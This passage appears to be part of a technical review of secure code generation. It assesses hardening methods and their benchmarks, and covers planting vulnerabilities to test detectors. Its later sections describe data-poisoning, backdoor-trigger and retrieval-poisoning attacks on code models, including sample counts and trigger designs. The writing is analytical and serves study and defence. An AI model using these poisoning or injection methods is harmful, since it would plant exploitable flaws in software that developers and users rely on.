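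These counts probably overstate the damage. If a model's answers vary between attempts, some tasks it solved once will fail on a second attempt even without hardening. Averages over all the tasks avoid this problem. With GPT-3.5, PromSec lowered the share of working programs on BigCodeBench from 51 to 32 per cent, and the share that both worked and passed all three static analyzers from 32 to 24 per cent. With the stronger GPT-4o, the share that did both fell only from 38 to 36 per cent.

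Dai and colleagues also tried a more forgiving measure. A program that passes a share *p* of its functional tests, and in which the scanners find nothing, earns a credit of

(e^p − 1) / (e − 1)

so passing half the tests earns about 38 per cent of the full credit. GPT-3.5's score still fell with PromSec, from 44 to 38 per cent, so the loss wasn't just a matter of programs that narrowly missed a full pass.

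Constrained decoding did best overall. It raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure for CodeLlama and Mistral, but lowered it for DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder. It had an advantage, because Dai and colleagues chose its constraints after scanning the unhardened model's code for flaws. It could still introduce new flaws. When asked to copy a spreadsheet, Qwen2.5-Coder originally used a safe library function, but with constrained decoding it put the file names into a system command, which an attacker could exploit.

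The scanners were also unreliable. CodeQL, which the developers of SVEN and SafeCoder had relied on, passed nearly every program, hardened or not. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, it found 2 of 21 real vulnerabilities. The language model Llama 3.3 found all 21, but only because it flagged every program in the sample.

The open models in this study were small, most with about 7 billion parameters, and Dai and colleagues chose them to match the original experiments. Changing a model's weights or its choice of words may disrupt a small model more than a large one. The smaller loss with GPT-4o is consistent with that, although the study could test only PromSec on the commercial models because the other methods need access to a model's internals.

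### An audit that ran the code

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, went further with SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. They used Python tasks whose unit tests check both function and security, and put each program through two static analyzers and GPT-4o as well. The percentages below are shares of all the programs the methods should have produced, so an attempt with no output counts as a failure:

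| Percentage of expected programs | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL finds no flaw | 66.3 | 64.8 | 98.5 |
| Bandit finds no flaw | 61.2 | 54.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o judges it secure | 7.0 | 10.1 | 20.6 |
| Passes the unit tests | 5.8 | 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Reported as passing every check | 7.0 | 10.2 | 15.5 |
| Does not run correctly | 46.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |

Tessa and colleagues report that SVEN's score fell from 66.3 to 7.0 per cent once its code had to pass every check, and SafeCoder's fell from 54.6 to 10.2 per cent. They attribute both starting figures to CodeQL, but SafeCoder's 54.6 is from Bandit.

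The final figures have a more serious problem. The share of programs that pass the unit tests and three other checks can't exceed the share that pass the unit tests, yet in these figures it does for all three methods. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the reported figures almost exactly match GPT-4o's verdicts, which suggests the calculation left out the unit tests. The true rates can be no higher than 5.8 per cent for SVEN and 3.0 per cent for SafeCoder, so the fall was steeper than the paper reports.

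We can't tell from the table whether hardening caused the fall, because it has no row for the same models without hardening. SVEN ran on CodeGen models with at most about 6 billion parameters. On HumanEval, an easy programming benchmark, the 2.7-billion-parameter version solved 14.0 per cent of problems on the first attempt without SVEN's prefix and 11.7 per cent with it. A model that weak would have failed most of the audit's tasks even without hardening. The audit is good evidence that analyzers score broken code highly, but it doesn't reliably show how much harm SVEN or SafeCoder does.

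PromSec's failures show that a repair loop can produce code that no longer does what was requested. One request was for a function named `create_private_key`. PromSec produced a short script that created a strong key and printed it, but the script had no function of that name, so the test program had nothing to call. Every round of rewriting had improved the security report, but no step had checked whether the code still matched the request.

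The audit also reworded the comments in the prompts. When a comment asked for something insecure, such as switching off input validation, the share of SVEN's programs that CodeQL classified as secure fell by 13 points from 93.7 per cent, and SafeCoder's fell by 8 points from 89.0. Some of that drop came from the models following the instruction. It is more worrying that SVEN's share fell by 9 points and SafeCoder's by 3 when the audit rephrased comments as a beginner's informal questions without changing the task.

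### Methods that try to keep the code working

Newer methods measure how much functionality is lost in making code safer, and try to reduce that loss. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) trains a separate model to recognise vulnerabilities and uses its output as the reward. It reports a gain of about 10 per cent on a measure that requires code to be both secure and correct, whereas earlier methods often lowered that measure by 14 to 54 per cent.

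Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, tried directly changing a small part of a model's weights. The best method took less than two minutes. Editing raised the share of secure code by 15 to 25 per cent for the types of flaw in the editing data, but the gain did not always carry over to other types, and the edited models became worse at ordinary programming. A further round of training recovered 12 to 16 percentage points of the lost programming performance and kept most of the security gain. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the security results were measured with CodeQL, so the doubts about the older methods apply here too.

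*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* compared fine-tuning with three kinds of prompt on five models, including larger commercial ones such as GPT-5. Fine-tuning removed the most weaknesses. Every strategy eliminated SQL injection, but missing limits on how often a visitor can send requests were much harder to fix. When a model added code to check its input, that code often contained a new weakness. CodeQL was again the only tool used to detect weaknesses.

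### Knowing the rule and applying it

*SoK: AI Secure Code Generation* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models don't know how to write secure code, using 6,382 questions drawn from 456 published rules for secure programming. The questions covered what a rule requires, why breaking it is dangerous, how to apply it and when it is relevant. In one, a website shows a user someone else's profile without a permission check, and the model has to decide whether the cause is unsanitized input or a missing authorization check.

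The models' average scores ranged from 86 to 97 per cent, depending on the model and the set of rules. They did best on general rules for web applications and worst on explaining why low-level mistakes in C and C++ are dangerous. Security training made almost no difference. SafeCoder's version of Qwen2.5-14B scored within a point of the original, and PurpCode's version did slightly worse.

The same models did far less well when they had to write programs. Patir and colleagues used CWEval's small tasks and BaxBench's web back ends:

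| Percentage of tasks | CWEval, working | CWEval, working and secure | CWEval, secure among working | BaxBench, working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini** | 84.9 | 60.5 | 71.3 | 34.2 |
| with a security prompt | 82.4 | 72.3 | 87.8 | 38.3 |
| with self-critique | 59.7 | 57.1 | 95.8 | 30.6 |
| as a coding agent | 96.6 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 41.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 68.9 | 41.2 | 59.8 | 3.8 |
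| with a security prompt | 68.1 | 42.9 | 63.0 | 5.1 |
| with self-critique | 48.7 | 37.0 | 75.9 | 7.4 |
| trained with SafeCoder | 65.5 | 40.3 | 61.5 | 8.4 |
| trained with PurpCode | 51.3 | 30.3 | 59.0 | 4.6 |

An appendix gives SafeCoder's BaxBench result as 4.8 per cent, but only 8.4 fits the paper's own breakdown by programming language.

The security prompt clearly helped GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on CWEval. Twenty tasks went from failing the security test to passing it, and six went from passing to failing. The number of working programs did not change significantly. Most of the gains came on tasks where the model had already written working code that lacked only the security defence.

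Self-critique lowered the share of programs that worked by 25 points and slightly lowered the share that were both working and secure. Among the programs that did work, 95.8 per cent were secure, but that figure alone overstates the benefit because it leaves out the programs that failed.

One of the broken programs used AES, a standard method of encryption. AES encrypts data in blocks, and a "mode" determines how the blocks are combined. The task required a mode called CBC, and the flaw to avoid was a predictable starting value. After criticizing its own code, the model switched to GCM, a newer mode that also detects tampering and that many security specialists would prefer. But the program at the other end still used CBC and could not decrypt the message. The model should have kept CBC and chosen the starting value at random. In a real project, the same change could leave the rest of the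 system unable to read years of stored data.

Patir and colleagues describe the difference between the quiz and programming scores, 48 points on CWEval and 73 on BaxBench, as a gap between knowledge and its use. Those numbers mean little by themselves, because many of the quiz questions offer only two answers. Guessing would get about half of those right but would almost never produce a working back end. Choosing the right answer when a question mentions authorization is also easier than remembering authorization when a request doesn't mention it.

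SafeCoder's version of Qwen could explain why text from visitors needs escaping, yet in one task it put a visitor's text straight into a web page. In another, an attacker could insert extra instructions into the server's reply by adding a line break to a value. The model applied the rule "validate input", but it checked only that the value was valid UTF-8, the usual encoding for text. Line breaks are valid UTF-8, so the attack still worked.

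More detailed reminders did not solve this. When the researchers put the relevant rules into the prompt, the share of working programs that were secure rose by 12 points, but fewer programs worked, and the share of all programs that were both working and secure fell by about one point.

The largest gain came from letting GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini work as an agent with a file system and a command line. Its share of programs on CWEval that both worked and were secure rose from 60.5 to 91.6 per cent, even though it received no security feedback. For small tasks like these, the ability to run and correct the code seems to have mattered more than any of the hardening methods. The agents in CASE-Bench, which had to find a project's own safeguards among many files, benefited much less.

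### Sixty-six techniques against repeated sampling

Self-critique and repair loops call the model several times for each task, while the usual baseline calls it once, so some of the reported gain could come from the extra attempts. Kadam tested this with a simple alternative, best-of-n. The model writes several programs for the same request, a script discards those that fail the examples given in the task, and static analyzers rank the rest. The user keeps the program with the fewest serious warnings.

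Kadam compared 66 published techniques for improving the readability, speed or security of code with best-of-n on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model released long after SVEN and SafeCoder. Kadam retrained the techniques that required training, including SafeCoder, on this model. Published results were available for 52 of the 66 techniques, and the new implementations came within 5 per cent of those results for 48 of them.

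The 66 comparisons tested each technique on its main target against best-of-n, which draws a few samples and picks one. One technique beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, 22 did worse by more than that margin, and 43 fell within it. Chance alone would produce about two winners in 66 comparisons. The only winner, CodeChain, aims at readability, so no security technique was clearly better than best-of-n.

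The comparison somewhat disadvantages techniques that use fewer model calls. Best-of-n used about four calls per task, while most of the trained models used one. Kadam also compared each family of techniques with a version of best-of-n that used a similar number of calls. In that comparison, 19 of the 66 did better on every measure of their target, up from 16. These counts ignore the margin of error, which was typically about six points on CWEval, so a technique with a real but modest benefit could easily be among the 43.

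Of the 29 security techniques, 23 led to fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than best-of-n did, but only 6 produced a higher share of programs that both worked and were secure on CWEval. Judging the techniques by warnings alone would therefore overstate how many improve on best-of-n.

Kadam ran a smaller set of techniques on Claude Opus 5.5, which makes this the best evidence on whether the earlier findings hold for a frontier model. Every row except the first allows up to four calls per task:

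| Claude Opus 5.5 | Programs with a security warning | CWEval, working and secure | BaxBench, working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 42.7% | 74.9% | 58.5% |
| Instruction to write good code | 37.8% | 66.9% | 55.1% |
| Self-critique | 38.1% | 71.7% | 59.5% |
| Repair guided by analyzers | 13.8% | 79.9% | 61.5% |
| Best of four | 31.2% | 78.2% | 60.5% |

Analyzer-guided repair cut the share of programs with a warning by two thirds, but the gains on CWEval and BaxBench were within the margin of error, which is about five points in the last two columns. The mismatch between warnings and successful attacks therefore persists in a frontier model.

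On CWEval, self-critique reduced the number of working programs from GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini by about 30 per cent, but Opus 5.5 produced about as many working and secure programs with self-critique as without it. Kadam's version of self-critique differs from the one that Patir and colleagues used, so the choice of model may not explain the whole difference in results.

Instructions in the prompt gave inconsistent results. In Kadam's test, the instruction naming the quality to aim for lowered Opus 5.5's result on CWEval by 8 points but raised Gemma's from 49 to 59 per cent. The security prompt that helped GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini may therefore not help other models, so a team would have to test a prompt on the model it uses.

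None of these experiments applied SVEN's prefixes, SafeCoder's training or constrained decoding to a frontier closed model, because outsiders generally cannot access the weights or control the choice of tokens. The findings about deleted code and junk output come from much weaker models and may not apply to frontier ones. For developers who can choose their model, a stronger one made more difference than any technique in Kadam's main experiment. At most 40 per cent of Gemma 4 31B's BaxBench programs were both working and secure with any of those techniques, compared with 58.5 per cent for Opus 5.5 in a single attempt.

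## Planting vulnerabilities on purpose to test generators and detectors

To find out how many vulnerabilities a detector misses, researchers need programs whose vulnerabilities they already know. They rarely know all the vulnerabilities in ordinary software, so they plant some themselves, a method called controlled vulnerability injection. The organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted 63 vulnerabilities and could therefore report that the teams missed nine of them.

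Researchers can also use injection to test a generator, by asking it for a particular flaw and checking whether the code it produces contains that flaw. Attackers plant flaws too, for example by hiding vulnerable examples in a model's training data, as Improta (2025) describes in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*.

### Why known vulnerabilities are not enough

An alternative is to collect vulnerabilities already found and fixed. Researchers usually search open-source projects for changes that fixed a CVE and label the functions those changes altered as vulnerable. But programmers often alter other functions in the same change, and those get the label too. *Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of wrong labels in such datasets at 20 to 71 per cent. Some datasets also consist almost entirely of duplicates.

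Collecting vulnerabilities carefully is slow. In *LAVA*, Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016) mention an earlier team that needed about six months to document 14 vulnerabilities well. Published flaws also become less useful as test material over time, because developers may have tuned their tools on them.

Planting a flaw makes labelling easier. Someone examining unfamiliar code has to work out which of hundreds of possible flaws it contains, if any. Researchers who start with safe code and request one named flaw only have to check whether that flaw is now present. As Carleo and colleagues point out, they can discard the samples where it isn't. A sample is then mislabelled only if the check reports a flaw that isn't there.

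### From fault injection to LAVA

Engineers who build dependable systems have long practised fault injection, deliberately causing a fault to see whether the system copes. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues describe one experiment in which researchers changed the stopping conditions of loops in the email program Pine to see whether it would remain usable. Vulnerability injection also plants faults deliberately, but to test the tools that are supposed to find them. *Neural Fault Injection* (2024) proposes that testers describe a fault in ordinary language and have a language model write it, but leaves the experiments to later work.

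LAVA was an early system for planting vulnerabilities automatically in large numbers. It works on C programs in five steps:

1. Run the program on an ordinary input and track where each byte goes.
2. Find bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, so that changing them doesn't alter its course.
3. Pick a later operation that could damage memory, such as copying a block of data.
4. Edit the code so that the operation goes wrong when those bytes hold one particular value.
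5. Compile the program and confirm that an input with that value triggers the flaw.

Four bytes can hold about 4.3 billion values, so an ordinary input is very unlikely to trigger the flaw. The input from the last step proves that each flaw is real.

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues planted 2,265 flaws in four small Linux programs. They ran two tools on each program for five hours: a fuzzer, and a symbolic execution tool, which calculates what input would lead to a given point in the code. Together the tools found 41 flaws, less than 2 per cent. However, 2,136 of the flaws were in one program, `who`, where many shared a location and the symbolic execution tool could find only one per location. In the other three programs, the tools found 23 of 129 flaws, 18 per cent. A miss rate therefore depends heavily on where researchers plant the flaws.

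LAVA plants only memory errors, and its creators doubted that the method would extend to logic errors or flaws in cryptography. It therefore can't plant missing permission checks or weak encryption, which are common in generated code. Pewny and Holz's *EvilCoder*, from the same year, makes existing safe code vulnerable instead of adding a new flaw. Language models can alter safe code in this way to create many more types of flaw.

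### De Luca's experiment

From February to September 2025, De Luca studied vulnerability injection at the University of Coimbra in Portugal by asking open-source language models to write code containing a specified type of vulnerability. De Luca compared pre-trained models, used as released, with models fine-tuned for the task. De Luca also compared prompts on their own with prompts accompanied by relevant material retrieved from an outside collection, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

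De Luca's slides report results from six models on two measures. Syntactic similarity is how closely the code's structure matches that of an expected answer. The semantic measure is whether the code contains the flaw requested in the prompt. Fine-tuned models without retrieval did best on similarity, while pre-trained models with retrieval did best on the semantic measure.

The greeting page shows how a similarity score can be a poor measure of whether code has the requested flaw. Suppose the prompt requests a page with a cross-site scripting flaw, and the expected answer is the unsafe version. A model that returns the safe version has failed, but it scores high on similarity because its code differs from the expected answer only in the call to `escape`. Another model might put the visitor's name unescaped into a page template. Its code has the right flaw but looks quite different from the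 expected answer.

Fine-tuning typically trains a model to reproduce its examples token by token, which would raise similarity. A retrieved example shows the model what the requested flaw looks like, which would help it plant the right one. This may explain the ranking, but De Luca gives no success rates, so the differences may be small. For labelled test material, the semantic measure matters more because it shows whether the code contains the labelled flaw.

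The model family explained more than half of the variation in the results, according to De Luca, so results from one family are a poor guide to another. The experiment included only six models, and a different selection could change that share considerably. It also can't show how often these models write vulnerable code by accident, because a capable model might plant any flaw on request and still write secure code otherwise.

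De Luca's October 2025 report lists no publication on the experiment. The closest later work is by Carleo and colleagues, who include De Luca's supervisors in Naples and Coimbra. They found that larger models planted a named flaw much more reliably than the smallest did.

### How AVIATOR plants a flaw

Lbath, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *AVIATOR*, divide the job among 13 components, nine of them language-model agents and four of them ordinary tools. They based the design on interviews with three security researchers, two of whom are co-authors. Given a safe C or C++ function and a type of flaw, the system goes through these stages:

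1. **Understanding.** A model describes what the function does and how data moves through it.
2. **Finding the safeguards.** A model lists whatever currently prevents the flaw, such as a check on the length of the input.
3. **Editing.** A model changes the function, with four similar pairs of safe and vulnerable functions as examples.
4. **Checking.** The system rejects edits that change only comments or spacing. A static analyzer and further models then examine the rest.
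5. **Retrying.** If the flaw is missing, the system repairs the edit or starts again, up to a fixed limit.

The researchers tested AVIATOR on three sets of code:

| Code | Judge | Requested flaw present |
|---|---|---|
| 34 small test programs | Model checker | 95% |
| 38 more complex synthetic programs | Model checker | 91% |
| 100 functions from real projects | Three of the researchers | 93% (90 of the 97 they could judge) |

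The model checker explores a program's possible executions up to a set length, so it is a stricter test than a pattern-matching analyzer. On the 38 synthetic programs, a single model that did everything in one prompt succeeded 31 per cent of the time. The full set of stages raised this to 85 per cent, and fine-tuning the editing model on real vulnerabilities raised it to 91 per cent.

Lbath and colleagues also tried rewarding the editing model for similarity to the expected code, but the result was 84 per cent, no better than leaving the model alone. They suggest that planting a flaw usually changes only a few lines, so a failed attempt can look almost as similar to the expected code as a successful one. This supports the explanation of De Luca's split result.

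AVIATOR had trouble with flaws that depend on code outside the function or that have only a vague definition. It planted one of four confidentiality flaws at first, and three of the four once the researchers named a more specific weakness. The researchers lacked complete tests for the functions from real projects, so they could not confirm that an attacker could exploit the flaws planted in them.

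### Training detectors on planted flaws

A planted flaw can have the right label and still be unlike anything a programmer would write. One test of realism is whether a detector gets better at finding real flaws after training on planted ones. Lbath and colleagues trained four detectors on each of two datasets, with and without 5,000 planted functions, and compared AVIATOR with earlier injection systems. They report an average gain in F1 of 21.8 per cent over no extra data. This is a relative gain. In absolute terms, the average over the eight combinations rose by 2.3 percentage points:

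| Added to the training data | Planted samples with the right flaw | Detectors' average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 14.3% |
| Copies of the vulnerable functions already there | – | 15.1% |
| Flaws planted by VGX | 90% | 14.0% |
| Flaws planted by VulScribeR | 82% | 16.3% |
| Flaws planted by AVIATOR | 93% | 16.6% |

VGX, which makes small edits based on patterns from past vulnerabilities, planted the intended flaw more often than VulScribeR, which uses a language model. But detectors trained on VGX's flaws did slightly worse than detectors trained without extra data, so a high injection rate does not guarantee that the flaws are realistic enough to learn from.

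AVIATOR's lead over VulScribeR is only about 0.3 points, and the researchers reported each detector's best run or checkpoint, so the lead could be due to chance. The gain from adding AVIATOR's data was also entirely in the weaker combinations. The two that began with F1 scores above 20 per cent barely changed.

All these scores are low, partly because of inaccurate labels, the problem that injection is meant to solve. Half of the tests used BigVul, a dataset whose labels were only 25 per cent accurate, according to an audit. If that figure applies to the functions labelled vulnerable and the safe labels are right, a perfect detector would score only 40 per cent, because it would correctly leave three quarters of those functions unflagged. A detector that flagged every function in BigVul's test set would score about 11 per cent, roughly what two of the four detectors scored before they had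 extra data.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Planted flaws can also help estimate how many natural ones a program contains. The method, called error seeding, resembles how biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by releasing tagged fish and checking what share of a later catch has tags.

Suppose that a company plants *S* flaws in its code and a detector finds *s* of them, along with *n* natural flaws. The detector's recall on planted flaws is *s*/*S*. If its recall on natural flaws is the same, then *n* is that share of the natural total, so

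estimated number of natural flaws = n × S / s

Suppose a company plants 100 flaws, and its detector finds 60 of them along with 30 natural flaws. The company would estimate that the code has 30 × 100 / 60, or 50, natural flaws in total, and conclude that 20 remain undetected.

The main objection to injection is that planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. If the detector finds natural flaws only half as often as planted ones, its recall on them is 30 per cent and the true total is 100. The company would see exactly the same three numbers in every row of this table:

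| How often the detector finds natural flaws | Natural flaws in total | Still undiscovered |
|---|---|---|
| As often as planted ones | 50 | 20 |
| Half as often | 100 | 70 |
| A tenth as often | 500 | 470 |

Planting more flaws would measure *s*/*S* more precisely but would not show which row is right. To find that out, the company needs to take natural flaws it found by another method and check how many the detector also finds.

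Whoever plants the flaws also decides how hard they are to find. In a separate test by Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues, the fuzzer found none of the 12 flaws that only a single four-byte value could trigger, but it found nine of 12 when about one value in 16 could trigger them.

### Planted and real flaws in the same programs

*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) compared planted and real flaws by running eight fuzzers for a total of more than 80 years of processor time, mostly on programs from Rode0day, a competition to find planted bugs. Three of these programs contained 204 planted flaws and at least 50 real ones that other people had already reported. The fuzzers found 155 of the planted flaws and none of the real ones, so the seeding formula would have estimated that the programs had no real flaws.

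That comparison is unfair to the fuzzers. Most of the real flaws show up only with a tool that detects memory errors, which the researchers did not run. In tcpdump, which records network traffic, 17 of the real flaws could occur only with command-line options that the researchers did not use. The programs had also been through years of security testing, so the flaws that were easy to find were probably already gone.

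The program `file`, which identifies file types, offers a fairer but much smaller comparison. The fuzzers found all 72 flaws planted in it, but neither of the two real flaws that would have shown up without the extra tool. In a later experiment, improved fuzzers found three of the program's four known real flaws, but only occasionally.

Location explains part of the difference. LAVA plants flaws along a path the program has already taken with an ordinary input. Bundt and colleagues found that 85 per cent of the 204 planted flaws lay at most one step from code the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. A fuzzer had to get through at least two functions outside that code to trigger either of the two real flaws in `file`.

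Many of the planted flaws also depended on a particular value that appeared in the program itself, which made them easier to find. AFL, a popular fuzzer, found 15 of 861 planted flaws by itself and 655 when the researchers gave it a list of constants copied from the program. A developer could use this trick to raise a tool's place in a ranking based on LAVA's flaws without making it much better at finding real ones.

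Bundt and colleagues still consider planted flaws useful for comparing tools, but recommend placing them farther from easily reached code and giving them more complex triggers. Flaws written by a language model don't need LAVA's artificial trigger values, but they may be recognizable in other ways. For example, early versions of AVIATOR added too many comments to the code they edited, and a detector trained on such samples could learn to detect the comments instead of the flaw.

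## Poisoned training data and other attacks on the generator

In data poisoning, an attacker slips chosen examples into a model's training data so that the model later writes vulnerable code. The attacker needs no access to the model. Model developers collect much of their training data from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where anyone can publish, and they rarely check it for security. Collecting only popular projects gives limited protection because attackers can fake a project's popularity, as Improta notes in *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* (2023).

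Ordinary mistakes in generated code are unintentional and reflect habits in public code. An attacker who poisons a generator chooses both the mistake and the kind of request that triggers it, and the generator otherwise works normally. The attacker also knows which flaw to look for in finished products, while someone hoping to exploit ordinary mistakes has to find them first.

Some attacks use a trigger, which is a phrase or other feature of the prompt that switches on the bad behaviour. A model that responds to a trigger has a backdoor. Other attacks have no trigger, so anyone who makes the right kind of request may receive flawed code.

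### Twenty altered examples

Cotroneo and colleagues tested poisoning without a trigger. They started with descriptions of Python code paired with safe snippets, and replaced some of the snippets with vulnerable ones that did the same job, without changing the descriptions. For example, a description of code for opening a secure connection might be paired with code that didn't check the server's certificate.

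They trained three models on this data. Seq2Seq was an older design that they trained from scratch, while CodeBERT and CodeT5+ had already been pre-trained on large amounts of code. In each run, they replaced between 5 and 40 snippets, or 0.7 to 5.8 per cent of the training data, with flaws from one of three groups. They then gave each model 100 new descriptions, and several of the researchers independently read the answers. None of the unpoisoned models wrote vulnerable code. With 20 altered snippets, or 2.9 per cent of the data, the share of vulnerable answers was:

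| Type of flaw planted | Seq2Seq | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input | 9% | 12% | 41% |
| Insecure configuration | 9% | 27% | 36% |
| Poor data protection, such as weak encryption | 6% | 33% | 33% |

Each figure comes from only 33 or 34 answers. When the researchers altered more snippets, the highest rate reached 81 per cent.

The pre-trained models' ordinary performance, measured by how closely the generated text matched a reference answer, barely changed. CodeBERT's average score went from 46.0 to 46.6 per cent and CodeT5+'s from 48.2 to 47.6, and neither change was statistically significant. Seq2Seq improved from 26.8 to 29.7 per cent, perhaps because the vulnerable snippets were shorter and easier to reproduce. A developer who watched only this score would have had no reason to suspect an attack. But text similarity is a crude measure of whether code works, and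 the researchers did not run functional tests.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. CodeT5+ had 220 million parameters, while even models considered small today have about 7 billion. The percentages may also make the attack look easier than it was. Two of the three groups had 73 examples each, of which 33 apparently went into the test set. If so, the 40 altered snippets were all of the group's remaining training examples, and the model had few safe answers to similar requests to learn from. An attacker on the open web would usually have to compete with many safe answers.

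### Looking for poison that has no trigger

Improta tested three ways to find the altered examples. Two examine the list of numbers that a trained model produces for each example. Spectral signature analysis looks for examples that stand out along the directions in which those numbers vary most. Activation clustering sorts the examples into two groups and treats one group as suspect. The third runs the static analyzer Semgrep on the code itself and needs no model.

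The test used 1,200 training examples and three small models: CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5. This table gives the results for Semgrep and for spectral signatures on CodeT5+, the model on which they worked best. The last column shows the F1 score of a detector that flagged every example:

| Share of data poisoned | Semgrep precision | Semgrep recall | Semgrep F1 | Spectral signatures F1 | Flagging everything F1 |
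|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 58% | 40% | 19% | 10% |
| 10% | 54% | 61% | 57% | 21% | 18% |
| 15% | 68% | 61% | 64% | 31% | 26% |
| 20% | 80% | 62% | 70% | 34% | 33% |

At a 20 per cent poisoning rate, spectral signatures did about as well as flagging every example. Activation clustering reached 40 per cent at best, and in one configuration it flagged 61 per cent of a clean dataset. Both methods rely on poisoned examples sharing some unusual feature. A trigger would provide one, but without a trigger, the model's internal representations of the altered snippets were much like those of any others.

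Semgrep did best, but its F1 score rose down the table mainly because more of the examples were poisoned. It found about the same share of the poisoned examples each time. Even the lowest poisoning rate in the test, 5 per cent, was higher than the 2.9 per cent that had worked against the earlier models. Larger models may represent code in ways that make poisoned examples easier to separate, but this test could not show whether they do.

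### Whether large models are safer

Large code models can carry backdoors. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) poisoned open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, using the formatting style of the developer's own code as the trigger. When the trigger was present, one model wrote code with the chosen flaw in up to 95 per cent of cases. Its results on ordinary coding tests fell by less than 6 per cent. However, the attackers in this scenario train the model themselves, on more than 13,000 examples for each type of flaw, and have to persuade developers to download it. The experiment therefore does not show how little public data an outsider would have to corrupt.

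*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays roughly constant as the training set grows, rather than rising in proportion to it. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training text.

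In this experiment, the models produced nonsense text after a trigger phrase. In smaller experiments, the researchers got models to switch from English to German, or to answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. They did not measure vulnerable code, which Anthropic says can be measured reliably only after further training for that task. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for larger models or for backdoors in code, which earlier research had found harder to create than backdoors that produce nonsense.

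The result may also depend on the trigger. A strange trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean data, so adding more clean data does little to counteract the poisoned examples. An attack without a trigger has to outweigh the safe answers to the same request, and a larger training set usually contains more of those. Such an attack could therefore need more poisoned examples as the training set grows.

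Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make poisoning more effective. They instructed a model to speak German and had it write lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

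They found the same pattern for three other behaviours:

| Behaviour when the trigger was present | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving harmful or otherwise misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading other handwritten digits as 7 (image classifier) | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples remove an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model could link German to either, and it tends to link it to the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simple regression model expresses this as

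L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)]

where *L* is how much of the trait appears when the trigger is present, *n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is how closely their tasks match, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* stand for the model's resistance to linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76 per cent, while unrelated data leaves it at 3.

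A batch of training examples can therefore seem harmless when vetted in a trial and still create a backdoor once it is combined with similar data. The finding does not extend to attacks without a trigger, since the German answers disappeared when the researchers removed the names from the prompts. The language models were also small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and none of the experiments measured the security of code.

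Souly and colleagues found that clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, which seems to contradict this, but they added the clean data after the poisoning ended, while Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned data. A company that discovers poison may therefore do better to remove it and continue training on clean data than to dilute it.

### Poisoning what the model reads at work

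An attacker can also corrupt the material in a model's prompt without changing the model. Many coding tools search a library for examples similar to the request and add them to the prompt. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) added 85 vulnerable functions to a library of 12,053 repaired ones, with comments that falsely described them as safe. They then made 85 ordinary requests, each for a task that one of these functions performed. Every poisoned function was among the top three examples retrieved.

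| Answers with the chosen flaw | No defence | With security advice in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 80% | 40% |
| Code Llama 13B | 93% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 80% | 60% |

The poisoned functions made up only 0.7 per cent of the library, but about a third of the examples in each prompt were poisoned because the attackers had anticipated every request. Rewording the requests made almost no difference, but the attack would not affect a request that the attackers had not foreseen. A language model judged whether each answer contained the flaw, so some verdicts may be wrong. The direction of the effect is still plausible, because harmless insecure examples elsewhere in a project also made models' code less secure in CASE-Bench.

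In *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026) put misleading comments, documentation and examples into the prompts of four older models. The average share of vulnerable answers rose from 3.5 to 37.4 per cent. The size of the increase is uncertain because the paper's own breakdowns average about 35 per cent by attack type and 25 per cent by flaw type.

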